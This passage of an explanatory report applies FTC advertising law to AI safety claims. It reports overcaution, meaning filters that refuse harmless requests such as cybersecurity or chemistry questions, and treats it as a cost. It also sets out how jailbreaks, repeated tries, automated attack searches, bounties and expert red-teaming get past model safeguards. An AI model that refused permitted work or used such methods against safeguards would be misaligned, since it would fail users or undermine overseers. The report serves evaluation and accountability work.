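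*Misguided*, Kelley Drye's commentary on the guidance, objects that agency staff abandoned the flexible traditional definition and made randomized trials the only acceptable evidence for health claims. This slightly overstates the change, since the guidance still accepts high-quality observational studies when trials are not feasible and experts consider such studies an acceptable substitute. But the flexible definition is a better model for AI, where no single method is as widely accepted as randomized trials are in medicine.

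### How much testing a court would allow the FTC to demand

Companies must also take account of research that contradicts their claims. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice and supplements, had spent more than $35 million on medical research by 2010. In one study, ten patients with narrowed neck arteries drank the juice for a year and nine did not. An indicator of plaque in the arteries fell by up to 30% among those who drank it and rose by 9% among the others. Two larger randomized trials, with 73 and 289 patients, then found no statistically significant difference between the juice and a placebo. The researchers had finished both trials by 2006, but in 2008 and 2009 POM ran a $1 million campaign that promoted the 30% figure without mentioning either trial.

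The FTC held POM liable for deceptive advertising and ordered the company to have at least two randomized controlled trials before claiming that a product treats or prevents any disease. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the finding of liability and a requirement of one trial, but ruled that requiring two for every such claim violated the First Amendment.

Srinivasan agreed that two trials provide more certainty than one, but observed that three would provide more than two. The FTC had to show a reasonable fit between its rule and the aim of preventing deception. Requiring at least two trials could keep consumers from learning about a single large, well-designed trial that experts considered conclusive. The agency's own experts had testified that one trial could be enough for two of the three diseases in the case.

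The court did not rule out requiring two trials where the FTC could justify it. In earlier cases, the agency had required two for claims that one painkiller worked better than another, partly because pain is subjective and comparing drugs makes it even harder to measure. By the same reasoning, a regulator would struggle to defend requiring two independent tests for every AI safety claim. It could more easily defend requiring a second team of attackers for the weapons claim, since the result may depend heavily on who is attacking.

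### When experts disagree

The competent-and-reliable standard depends on what a profession generally accepts, but AI testing is too new to have many accepted procedures. Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) concludes that evidence standards for AI performance claims are still developing. The law firm's note covers an FTC order against Workado, the seller of a tool for detecting AI-written text.

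Courts have responded to disagreement among experts in different ways. The FTC accused a supplement company, Lane Labs, of violating an earlier order. The FTC's experts objected that the company's studies had too few participants, used rats, and measured bone density when the company was claiming fewer fractures. Lane Labs' experts rebutted each criticism, and in 2009 the trial judge refused to find a violation over a mere difference of opinion among credible experts. Shaheen and colleagues report that an appeals court sent the case back the next year for a closer review of each claim. POM's experts also questioned the need for randomized trials, but the court in that case deferred to the FTC because substantial evidence supported the agency's view.

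It would be more practical for the FTC to start by rejecting the kinds of evidence that nearly all experts consider inadequate than to require the support of one expert or all of them. Most AI developers could probably find one credible expert, and they could hardly make any safety claims if every expert had to agree. Researchers may disagree about how many attackers a developer should hire, but few would accept a fixed list of public jailbreaks as proof that a model resists new ones. Such a list is the only evidence for Model M's unqualified claim to be "robust to jailbreaks", so the claim would fail even this modest test.

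When experts really are divided over the developer's evidence, the developer can say so in the claim. FTC staff allow carefully qualified claims about emerging science, but they warn that consumers tend to hear words such as "promising" and "preliminary" as praise.

### The EU Code and NIST's guidance

Official testing standards could reduce the uncertainty, because the FTC gives great deference to standards from government agencies and other authoritative bodies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, is among the most detailed. Developers do not have to sign it and can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

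The Code's quality standard for model evaluations is "high scientific and technical rigour," which has three components:

- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test. Developers might demonstrate it with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and measures to keep test questions out of the training data.
- External validity means that the results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Developers might document how the test differs from real use.
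- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Signatories must also use state-of-the-art methods to bring out everything a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), those methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and how the developer expects customers to use it. This would rule out testing the weapons claim only with casual users.

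The Code is an imperfect source of expert consensus. It defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best, which gives the companies under scrutiny a large role in setting the standard. It partly makes up for this by also referring to the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice. The Code also covers only "systemic risks," meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models to things like public health and safety, so it is more clearly relevant to Model M's weapons claim than to its self-harm claim.

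American guidance is voluntary too, and much of it is still in draft. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on choosing automated benchmark tests, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, acknowledges that consistent evaluation practices are "only beginning to emerge." According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft recommends that evaluators report the uncertainty in their results and avoid overgeneralizing from them. A developer that followed this advice after its model refused 495 of 500 prompts would report the uncertainty and limits of the 99% refusal rate along with the rate itself.

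In AI 800-3, NIST analyzed results for 22 leading models on three benchmarks and found that more elaborate statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a draft method for designing an assessment around an organization's needs, so it does not provide a common test that every developer should pass.

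This official guidance has an important gap. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices for automated evaluations, but they expressly exclude tests of safeguards, including refusal tests. Both of Model M's original claims rest on tests of this kind, so the FTC would probably have to rely on experts' views of the particular tests the developer ran.

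### Evidence from before and after publication

Whatever proof a claim needs, the developer must have it before making the claim, and the FTC gives later evidence only three limited uses.

Suppose that six months after Model M's release, university researchers test it on thousands of varied requests and also find that it refuses 99%. The FTC might decide not to bring a complaint, since the claim turned out to be true and the agency has limited resources. If the results first emerged at trial, the FTC could still hold the developer liable but impose a narrower order.

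Evidence gathered after publication can help in assessing the original proof only if it shows how reliable that proof was. Suppose nobody had checked Model M's automated grader before publication. If people later read the same 500 answers and agree with its grades, that suggests the missing check made no practical difference. But if the developer hires skilled attackers for the first time after publishing the claim that the model "is robust to jailbreaks," their results are new evidence and come too late to support the original claim.

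Later evidence can also undermine a claim that a company keeps making. POM continued to promote its 30% figure after two larger trials had cast doubt on it. System cards stay online, and salespeople may quote them for months. If Model M's developer learns of an attack that reliably defeats the safeguards, it should stop calling the model robust, however good its evidence was at release.

### Claims that nobody can prove

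A developer might object that this standard rules out any reassuring claim about catastrophic risks. No test can prove that a model will never help someone build a weapon, because the next attack could succeed however many have failed.

POM also objected that randomized trials were impractical, too expensive and sometimes unethical. Srinivasan answered that if a trial cost too much, the company could claim a lower level of support. It could still make a health claim backed by weaker medical evidence if it effectively disclosed the limitations of the research.

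Model M's developer could narrow its claim that the model "resists misuse for weapons" in the same way. It could report that six biologists each spent 40 hours trying to get instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, and that independent specialists judged none of the answers more useful than published sources. The developer can prove that statement if it ran the test and kept the results. An official reading it can also see what the test did not cover, such as chemical weapons or an attacker with more time.

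Narrowing a claim works only if readers notice and understand the limits. If a significant minority still take away the broader message, the FTC's staff advise the company to change the claim or drop it. Even a qualified claim is likely to be deceptive if stronger evidence contradicts it. A claim about six biologists can also be accurate even if the developer should not have released the model. The reasonable-basis rule applies to what a company says about its product, so a developer could release a dangerous model without breaking the rule if it never stated or implied that the model was safe.

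## Defining the attacker in a claim of jailbreak resistance

No test could show that Model M "is robust to jailbreaks," because the developer has not specified an attacker. The model might resist a casual user but not a determined expert, so the claim as stated is neither true nor false.

A claim that a model resists jailbreaking by every attacker is almost certainly false. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported for the UK AI Security Institute that testers had jailbroken every leading model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic acknowledged that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. Any model that ever refuses anything would satisfy a claim of resistance to at least one attacker.

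Leaving the attacker out of the claim does not protect the developer, because the FTC can hold a company to any reasonable meaning of its claim. A hospital may think the claim is about bored patients, while a government official may think it is about terrorists. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent, ideally including which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about them.

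### The parts of a threat model

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, much like a survival rate in a medical trial. The probability has a definite value only once the tester has specified what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have, and the conditions they work under. Comparing rates from tests with different conditions is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

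One of those conditions is the attacker's access to the model. A person using a chat window types messages through an account that the developer can suspend. An API, which lets other software use the model, allows an attacker to automate thousands of tries. A customer with fine-tuning access can train the model further, which may make it less likely to refuse. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run a private copy that the developer cannot monitor or update. Davies reported that models with published weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

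Skill at jailbreaking is separate from expertise in the subject of the attack. A chemist may not know how to get around a safeguard, and a practiced jailbreaker may be unable to tell whether the resulting chemistry is right. Anthropic scores the two separately in a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through the argument a hypothetical developer might make about novices, defined as people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. The people who test the safeguards must be more competent than such novices on average, and have good resources and incentives. Otherwise, their failures would be little evidence of what a novice could do.

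The attacker's time matters because a safeguard may only delay a jailbreak. According to Davies, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. It took 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content, so a single time for a whole model can hide large differences between subjects.

The number of tries an attacker gets depends partly on whether the developer suspends suspicious accounts. Banning testers would waste their time, so Clymer and colleagues suggest telling testers when they would have lost an account and adding the time an attacker would need to get a new one.

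Attackers also differ in what they know about the safeguards. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a new system of filters (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*), it explained the system's design to them and told them which of their submitted answers had passed. Most real attackers would know less, so the participants' failures are stronger evidence of resistance than failures by people without this information.

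The last part is the attacker's goal, which may be a single answer or a reusable bypass. A universal jailbreak is a bypass that works on most or all harmful requests in a subject. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because a person without expertise would need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of making a weapon. If a project requires detailed answers to ten questions, and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

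Testers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. The rules of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* require one prompt that gets the model to answer all five of the program's biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. An attack that worked on four of five questions would earn at most a partial award from OpenAI, but its 80% success rate would exceed FAR.AI's threshold. A developer that reports finding no universal jailbreak therefore has to define the term.

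A hospital may not care much about universal jailbreaks, which are bypasses that can be reused across many requests. One harmful answer can be enough to hurt a patient, so failing to find a universal jailbreak would be weak evidence that a model handles self-harm safely.

### What counts as a successful attack

A model can fail to refuse and still give no useful help, for instance because its answer is vague or wrong. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three models and graded the answers in several ways. One family of attacks had a success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching, which typically looks for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when another AI model graded the answers under stricter instructions.

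A better test of success is whether the attacker obtained usable harmful help, which testers can judge by comparing the answer with what the model would give without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as high for harmful detail as the average unguarded answer. Clymer and colleagues use a continuous scale from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model gives. Both methods depend on a grader, which can make mistakes.

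Two disputes in June 2026 depended on a different comparison, between the help a model gave an attacker and the help available elsewhere. Both concerned Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released with filters against cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak shortly after the release. Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak has to get past its core safeguards and provide meaningful help with a high-risk activity. It said that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

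Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for nearly three weeks. Anthropic argued that the method had exposed no unique capability, because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

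Anthropic's position makes sense for a claim about cyberattacks, because blocking help that any rival model would give does little to stop an attacker. Its draft severity scale takes the same approach. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

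The comparison works badly for other claims. Information about methods of self-harm is easy to find, but a hospital still does not want its chatbot to supply it. A developer should also decide what counts as meaningful help before testing, because one that decides after seeing an embarrassing answer could explain away almost any failure. After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published a detailed list of the uses its cybersecurity filters should block, so outsiders can check a reported jailbreak against it.

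### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose that each try at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next, then k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100, and 99% in 500. A developer could accurately report that its safeguards stop 99% of attempts, even though an attacker who tried 100 times would probably get through.

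An attacker may succeed just by repeating the same request. Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of a set of unchanged requests. Every request succeeded at least once when the answers were graded by keyword matching, and half did under the stricter grading. The researchers recommend reporting how failures accumulate over repeated tries, and comparing attacks only when each has had the same number of tries.

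The formula holds only if all requests are equally difficult. Suppose a developer tests 100 harmful requests and 1% of attempts succeed. If each request has the same 1% chance of succeeding, then 100 tries at each will succeed on about 63 of them. But the average would also be 1% if ten of the requests had a 10% chance and the other 90 had none. In that case, 100 tries at each would almost certainly succeed on those ten and could not succeed on the others. Whenever requests differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the average overstates how many requests will eventually succeed.

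Uneven protection isn't necessarily safer, though. An attacker who would settle for any one of the ten weak requests, and knows which they are, needs about ten tries on average instead of 100, while one who needs answers to all 100 will never get them. In the exercise described by Sharma and colleagues, testers got past the safeguards on the hardest of ten questions in only four reports, and on the easiest in more than 30. They advise testers to choose questions that malicious people would need answered.

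An average can also stay the same while the risk from repeated tries changes. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful prompts to a model while varying its temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The average success rate for a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but individual prompts' chances of success became much more spread out. A developer should therefore try each request many times and count how many eventually succeed, rather than estimate that number from the single-try average.

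Real attempts are rarely independent either. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try, and once someone shares a reliable bypass, others may succeed on their first attempt.

### One set of safeguards, four kinds of test

Developers can test jailbreak resistance with a fixed set of attacks, an automated search for new ones, paid experts, or an open bounty that rewards anyone who succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports all four for the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

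| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 30 public jailbreaks, applied to single requests | The model complied with 0% of the requests |
| Automated search | An AI agent with up to 400 turns per run, able to back up after being blocked | The agent got the model to complete 5% of a set of short tasks |
| Open bounty | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours, on an older model with similar safeguards | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on specific tasks |
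| Expert red-teaming | UK AI Security Institute staff, with a few hours and then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions within hours; later, some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |

If Anthropic had run only the fixed set, it could have reported a perfect score for safeguards that experts partly defeated within hours. Fixed attack sets overstate protection against attackers who adapt. They are still useful because they take little effort to run, so a developer can repeat the same set after every update and see whether anything has become worse. They can also support a precise claim about a known attack. For example, Anthropic reported that its retrained filters blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

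An automated search can support a claim about how well an attacker with a given tool would do. On the tasks in the table, the same agent succeeded 57% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, so the new safeguards made a large difference to that attacker. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It built a toolkit that recombines the elements of known jailbreaks and ran several hundred thousand prompts on four models. It estimated a cost of $58 for Grok 4.5. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

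Such a price is informative only about attackers who use that toolkit. FAR.AI calls the headline figures optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, adding expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

Paid experts can pursue a weakness for days and invent methods that no toolkit contains, but the result depends heavily on which experts the developer hires. One firm spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware from safeguards like Fable 5's and failed. Another found a way to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser, although adapting it to the launch version of the safeguards took five days. The AI Security Institute warned that its own results were interim, and that the time they took did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. Experts can show that a safeguard can fail, but if they don't break it, their result supports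 a claim only about people with similar skill and time.

In the same system card, Anthropic wrote that it expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts." This is a much better claim than "robust" because it specifies the attacker and the length of the attack. Whether the institute's results contradict it depends on what counts as a successful attack. The safeguards lasted a few hours if a useful answer to a single question is enough, but they lasted through the reported testing if the attacker has to complete a long cyberattack.

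A bounty brings in more people with more varied ideas, but the developer has less control over how hard they try. Participants in Fable 5's public bounty had no API access, so they could not automate their attacks heavily, and they could not rewind a conversation after being blocked. The success rate of 0.002% (two in 100,000 attempts) is less reassuring than it looks because it mixes serious attacks with idle ones. The size of the reward also affects who enters. OpenAI (2026) doubled its prize for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000, which might attract skilled people who ignored the smaller sum. The terms of OpenAI's earlier bounty put all findings under a nondisclosure agreement, which can limit what outsiders learn.

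A bounty can also miss people who would have succeeded. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that no participant found a universal jailbreak for one version of Anthropic's filters. Experts outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What resistance costs in refused harmless requests

A model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak and be useless. A claim of jailbreak resistance therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many harmless requests the same version of the model refuses.

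In the bounty described by Sharma and colleagues, the filters under attack were so strict that they would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a report. Participants had to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours they submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six.

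The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, fewer than 5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no filters. The bounty's participants never attacked this version. Sharma and colleagues make the difference clear, but a sales claim that cited "3,000 hours" and "0.38%" together would wrongly combine results from two different systems.

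A later exercise suggests that the distinction matters. Cunningham and colleagues tested filters of the same general design, adjusted to refuse only about 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that each got the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 hours' work. The change in strictness may not fully explain this result, because the model and the questions had also changed. Anthropic then redesigned the filters. The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak. Both results describe the same system, so a developer could reasonably report them together.

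A model can have a very low average refusal rate and still refuse some users often. In Anthropic's tests of sensitive but harmless requests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API and 0.49% on Claude.ai. Yet SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* quotes a security researcher at IBM who complained that the model rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post. One possible reason for the gap is that Fable 5 usually passes a blocked request to an older model, whose answer might not count as a refusal in the test.

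Anthropic had deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. The retrained filter that stopped Amazon's method also interrupted routine coding more often. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that their practical version refused harmless chemistry questions at a noticeably higher rate than its average. A hospital whose pharmacists ask about toxic doses should therefore request the refusal rate for questions like theirs, because the rate for all users could be far lower.

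### A claim that Model M's test could support

The AI Security Institute recommends combining several kinds of evidence, having third parties gather or assess some of it, and retesting regularly as new jailbreaks appear. The developer of Model M has tested it only against a fixed set of public attacks, but can still publish a claim that describes that test.

Developers are already narrowing their claims. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 said the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is more specific than "robust," but readers also need to know how thoroughly anyone searched for such a jailbreak, because the statement would be true even without a search.

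Suppose Model M's developer ran 40 public jailbreaks once on each of 50 harmful requests and defined success in advance as usable harmful help. Of the 2,000 attempts, 20 succeeded, on 12 different requests. The developer could then replace "is robust to jailbreaks" with this:

> Before release, we tried each of 40 publicly known jailbreaks once on each of 50 harmful requests in English, using Model M's chat interface. Twenty of the 2,000 attempts (1%) produced usable harmful help, and at least one attempt succeeded on 12 of the 50 requests (24%). We did not test repeated tries, attacks designed for Model M, or attackers who change their approach after a failure.

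## Choosing the sample behind a refusal rate

Model M's developer bases its claim that the model "refuses 99% of harmful requests" on 495 refusals in 500 prompts. To generalize from those prompts, the developer has to say which larger group of requests they represent and allow for chance in how they were picked.

### Which requests the percentage describes

Statisticians call the larger group the population and the source they draw the sample from the sampling frame. In an opinion poll, the frame might be a voter roll. An AI developer could draw harmful requests from its own logs of real conversations or from a public benchmark, or have its staff write them. Model M's developer had its staff write all 50 requests, so the sample reflects whatever they happened to think of.

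A useful description of the population covers what the requests ask for, who sends them, what languages they are in, and how common each kind is. The hospital's harmful requests would come largely from patients, some writing in Spanish, and many would be about self-harm or drug doses. A software company's harmful requests would more often be about malware. The same model could refuse 99% of the harmful requests at one and 90% at the other.

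NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Readers can confuse the two when a result is given as a single percentage. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test might happen to contain unusually easy questions. Model M's 99% claim is about generalized accuracy.

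Even the population of "similar questions" may be narrow. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against one another but about 0.06 against the real queries. The conversations were samples of ordinary use, so this gap does not show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. A developer that keeps logs of misuse is better placed than an outside researcher to draw a realistic sample.

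A random sample of those logs would contain very few requests about weapons, because such requests are rare. The developer can instead sample enough requests from each category to measure its refusal rate, then weight the results by how common each category is.

### How an average hides a weak category

Suppose Model M's 50 requests cover ten categories of harm, with five requests, and therefore 50 prompts, in each. If all five failures concern self-harm, the model refused 90% of the self-harm prompts and 100% of the others, and its overall refusal rate is still 99%.

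That average gives each category the same weight, which may not match the mix of requests any real customer receives. If 60% of the harmful requests at the hospital concern self-harm, the refusal rate would be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 100%, or 94%. The hospital would see six failures in every 100 harmful requests, not the one it expected. At a software company where only 1% of harmful requests concern self-harm, the rate would be 99.9%.

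Weighting by frequency can hide rare but dangerous failures. Requests for help with a biological weapon might make up one harmful request in 100,000, so a model could comply with all of them and its weighted average would hardly change. No single set of weights can describe both how often the model fails and how much harm the failures could do, so the developer should publish the rate for each category and each language next to the average.

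Publishing separate rates also shows how little evidence supports each one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators should analyze the parts of a benchmark separately and cannot rely on its total size. If a model fails on 5 of 50 self-harm prompts, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%, even if the prompts are independent.

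### An error bar for the 99%

A range of this kind is called a confidence interval. If a tester repeated the whole test many times with new samples, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true rate. The textbook formula for the interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of prompts. For Model M, p is 0.01 and n is 500, which gives a failure rate between 0.1% and 1.9%.

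The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which holds that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. It works poorly for small samples and for rates near zero. If a test finds no failures, the formula returns an interval of zero width, as if the model were certain never to fail. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Those simulations used true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and safety tests are harder because their failure rates are often near zero. With a true failure rate of 1%, a test of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of finding no failures, which produces a zero-width interval that excludes the true rate.

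Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which a tester can compute just as easily:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose Model M fails to refuse 5 of 500 independent prompts. At 95% confidence (z = 1.96), the Wilson interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%, so its refusal rate could be as low as 97.7%.

### Fifty requests in ten wordings

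The 500 prompts are 50 requests worded ten ways each, so they are not independent. A model that fails on one wording of a request is more likely to fail on another, so the ten results carry less information than results for ten unrelated requests would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of wordings per request and r is the correlation between results for wordings of the same request. The correlation is 0 when one wording's result doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when all ten wordings always give the same result. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 10 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 500 prompts provide about as much information as 135 independent ones.

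| Correlation (r) | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 500 | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 263 | 0.3% to 3.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 135 | 0.2% to 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 91 | 0.2% to 5.8% |

The developer can estimate r from its own results. The estimate would be about zero if the five failures fell on five different requests, about 0.26 if four of them were wordings of one request, and about 0.44 if all five were. At r = 0.3, the developer could reasonably claim that Model M refuses at least 95% of requests like the ones it tested.

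These intervals are approximate. Kaur calls putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent trials a rough shortcut, and recommends a statistical model that accounts for the correlation directly. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian method built around the groups gave intervals of the right width. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler method, redrawing whole questions at random, each with all its paraphrases, to see how much the result varies. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

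Varying the wording is still worthwhile. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models under test. Rewording a request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model from about one in a million to 19%. A developer that tried only the original wording would probably have recorded a refusal. But if the total is fixed at 500 prompts, using more requests with fewer wordings of each will usually give a more precise average.

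The developer also has to say what it counted. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted failures by prompt. Readers can therefore use the card to estimate the share of prompts that can draw a bad response (between 0.3% and 3.1%), but not the share of responses that were bad, which matters more to a user.

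### When a test finds no failures

Suppose Model M had refused every prompt. Its true failure rate, p, might still be above zero. By the same arithmetic as for repeated jailbreak attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

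p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a developer that wants to claim a failure rate under 1% needs about 300 trials with no failures. It needs about 3,000 for a rate under 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 for a rate under 1 in 10,000.

By this standard, Kaur finds ordinary benchmarks large enough for common failures but far too small for rare ones. AdvBench has 520 prompts, enough to support a claim that a model's failure rate is under 1%. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still have a 59% chance of passing all of them.

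Each failure raises the number of trials required. With one failure, a developer needs about 475 independent trials to support a claim of under 1%, and with five it needs about 1,050. To claim a refusal rate above 99% with this confidence, Model M's developer would therefore have to roughly double the size of its test, using independent prompts, and see no further failures. It should also fix the number of trials in advance, because a developer that keeps adding prompts until the result looks good enough will sometimes reach that result by luck.

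The 95% level is a convention, and a claim about catastrophic harm may require a stricter one. Kaur shows how to derive the number of trials from the stakes. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and considers releasing the worse model 100 times as bad as delaying the better one. That regulator should ask for 915 trials without a failure. If the two possible rates were 0.01% and 0.005%, the number would be about 92,000. For some categories of harm, no affordable benchmark would be large enough, and the developer would have to rely on other kinds of evidence.

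The trials must also be independent. Kaur counts 100 attempts by an expert who learns from each as one trial, so a developer cannot apply the rule of three to the raw number of attempts in a jailbreak bounty. Readers cannot apply it to a bare percentage either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% does not establish that there were no failures unless the developer gives the number of trials and its rounding rule. It could mean none in 20, or 4 in 1,000 rounded down.

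### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI product summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports the allegation that the company's accuracy claims led four major Texas hospitals to give it patient data.

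Under the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe hallucinations to support that figure. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, but a summary counts as a clean trial only if someone has checked it against the patient's records. At five minutes each, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours. Summaries of the same patient are also likely to share errors, which would raise the number needed.

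The state's investigation found that Pieces' metrics were "likely inaccurate." The company denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement did not resolve that dispute, and according to the National Law Review it imposed no financial penalty.

For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its AI's outputs, it must either clearly disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor and advertise only what the auditor's findings support. According to WilmerHale, the company also may not misrepresent its products' accuracy or its testing methods, and must tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and potentially harmful uses. The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance." Under Section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, breaking one is prima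 facie evidence of a violation of the state's deceptive-practices law, which is enough to prove the violation unless the company rebuts it. Pieces said the state could rescind the agreement after one year if asked.

These terms set no minimum sample, so Pieces could comply by disclosing a small test. The terms would still help a hospital, because it could apply the rule of three itself once it knew what counts as a severe hallucination and how many summaries the company checked.

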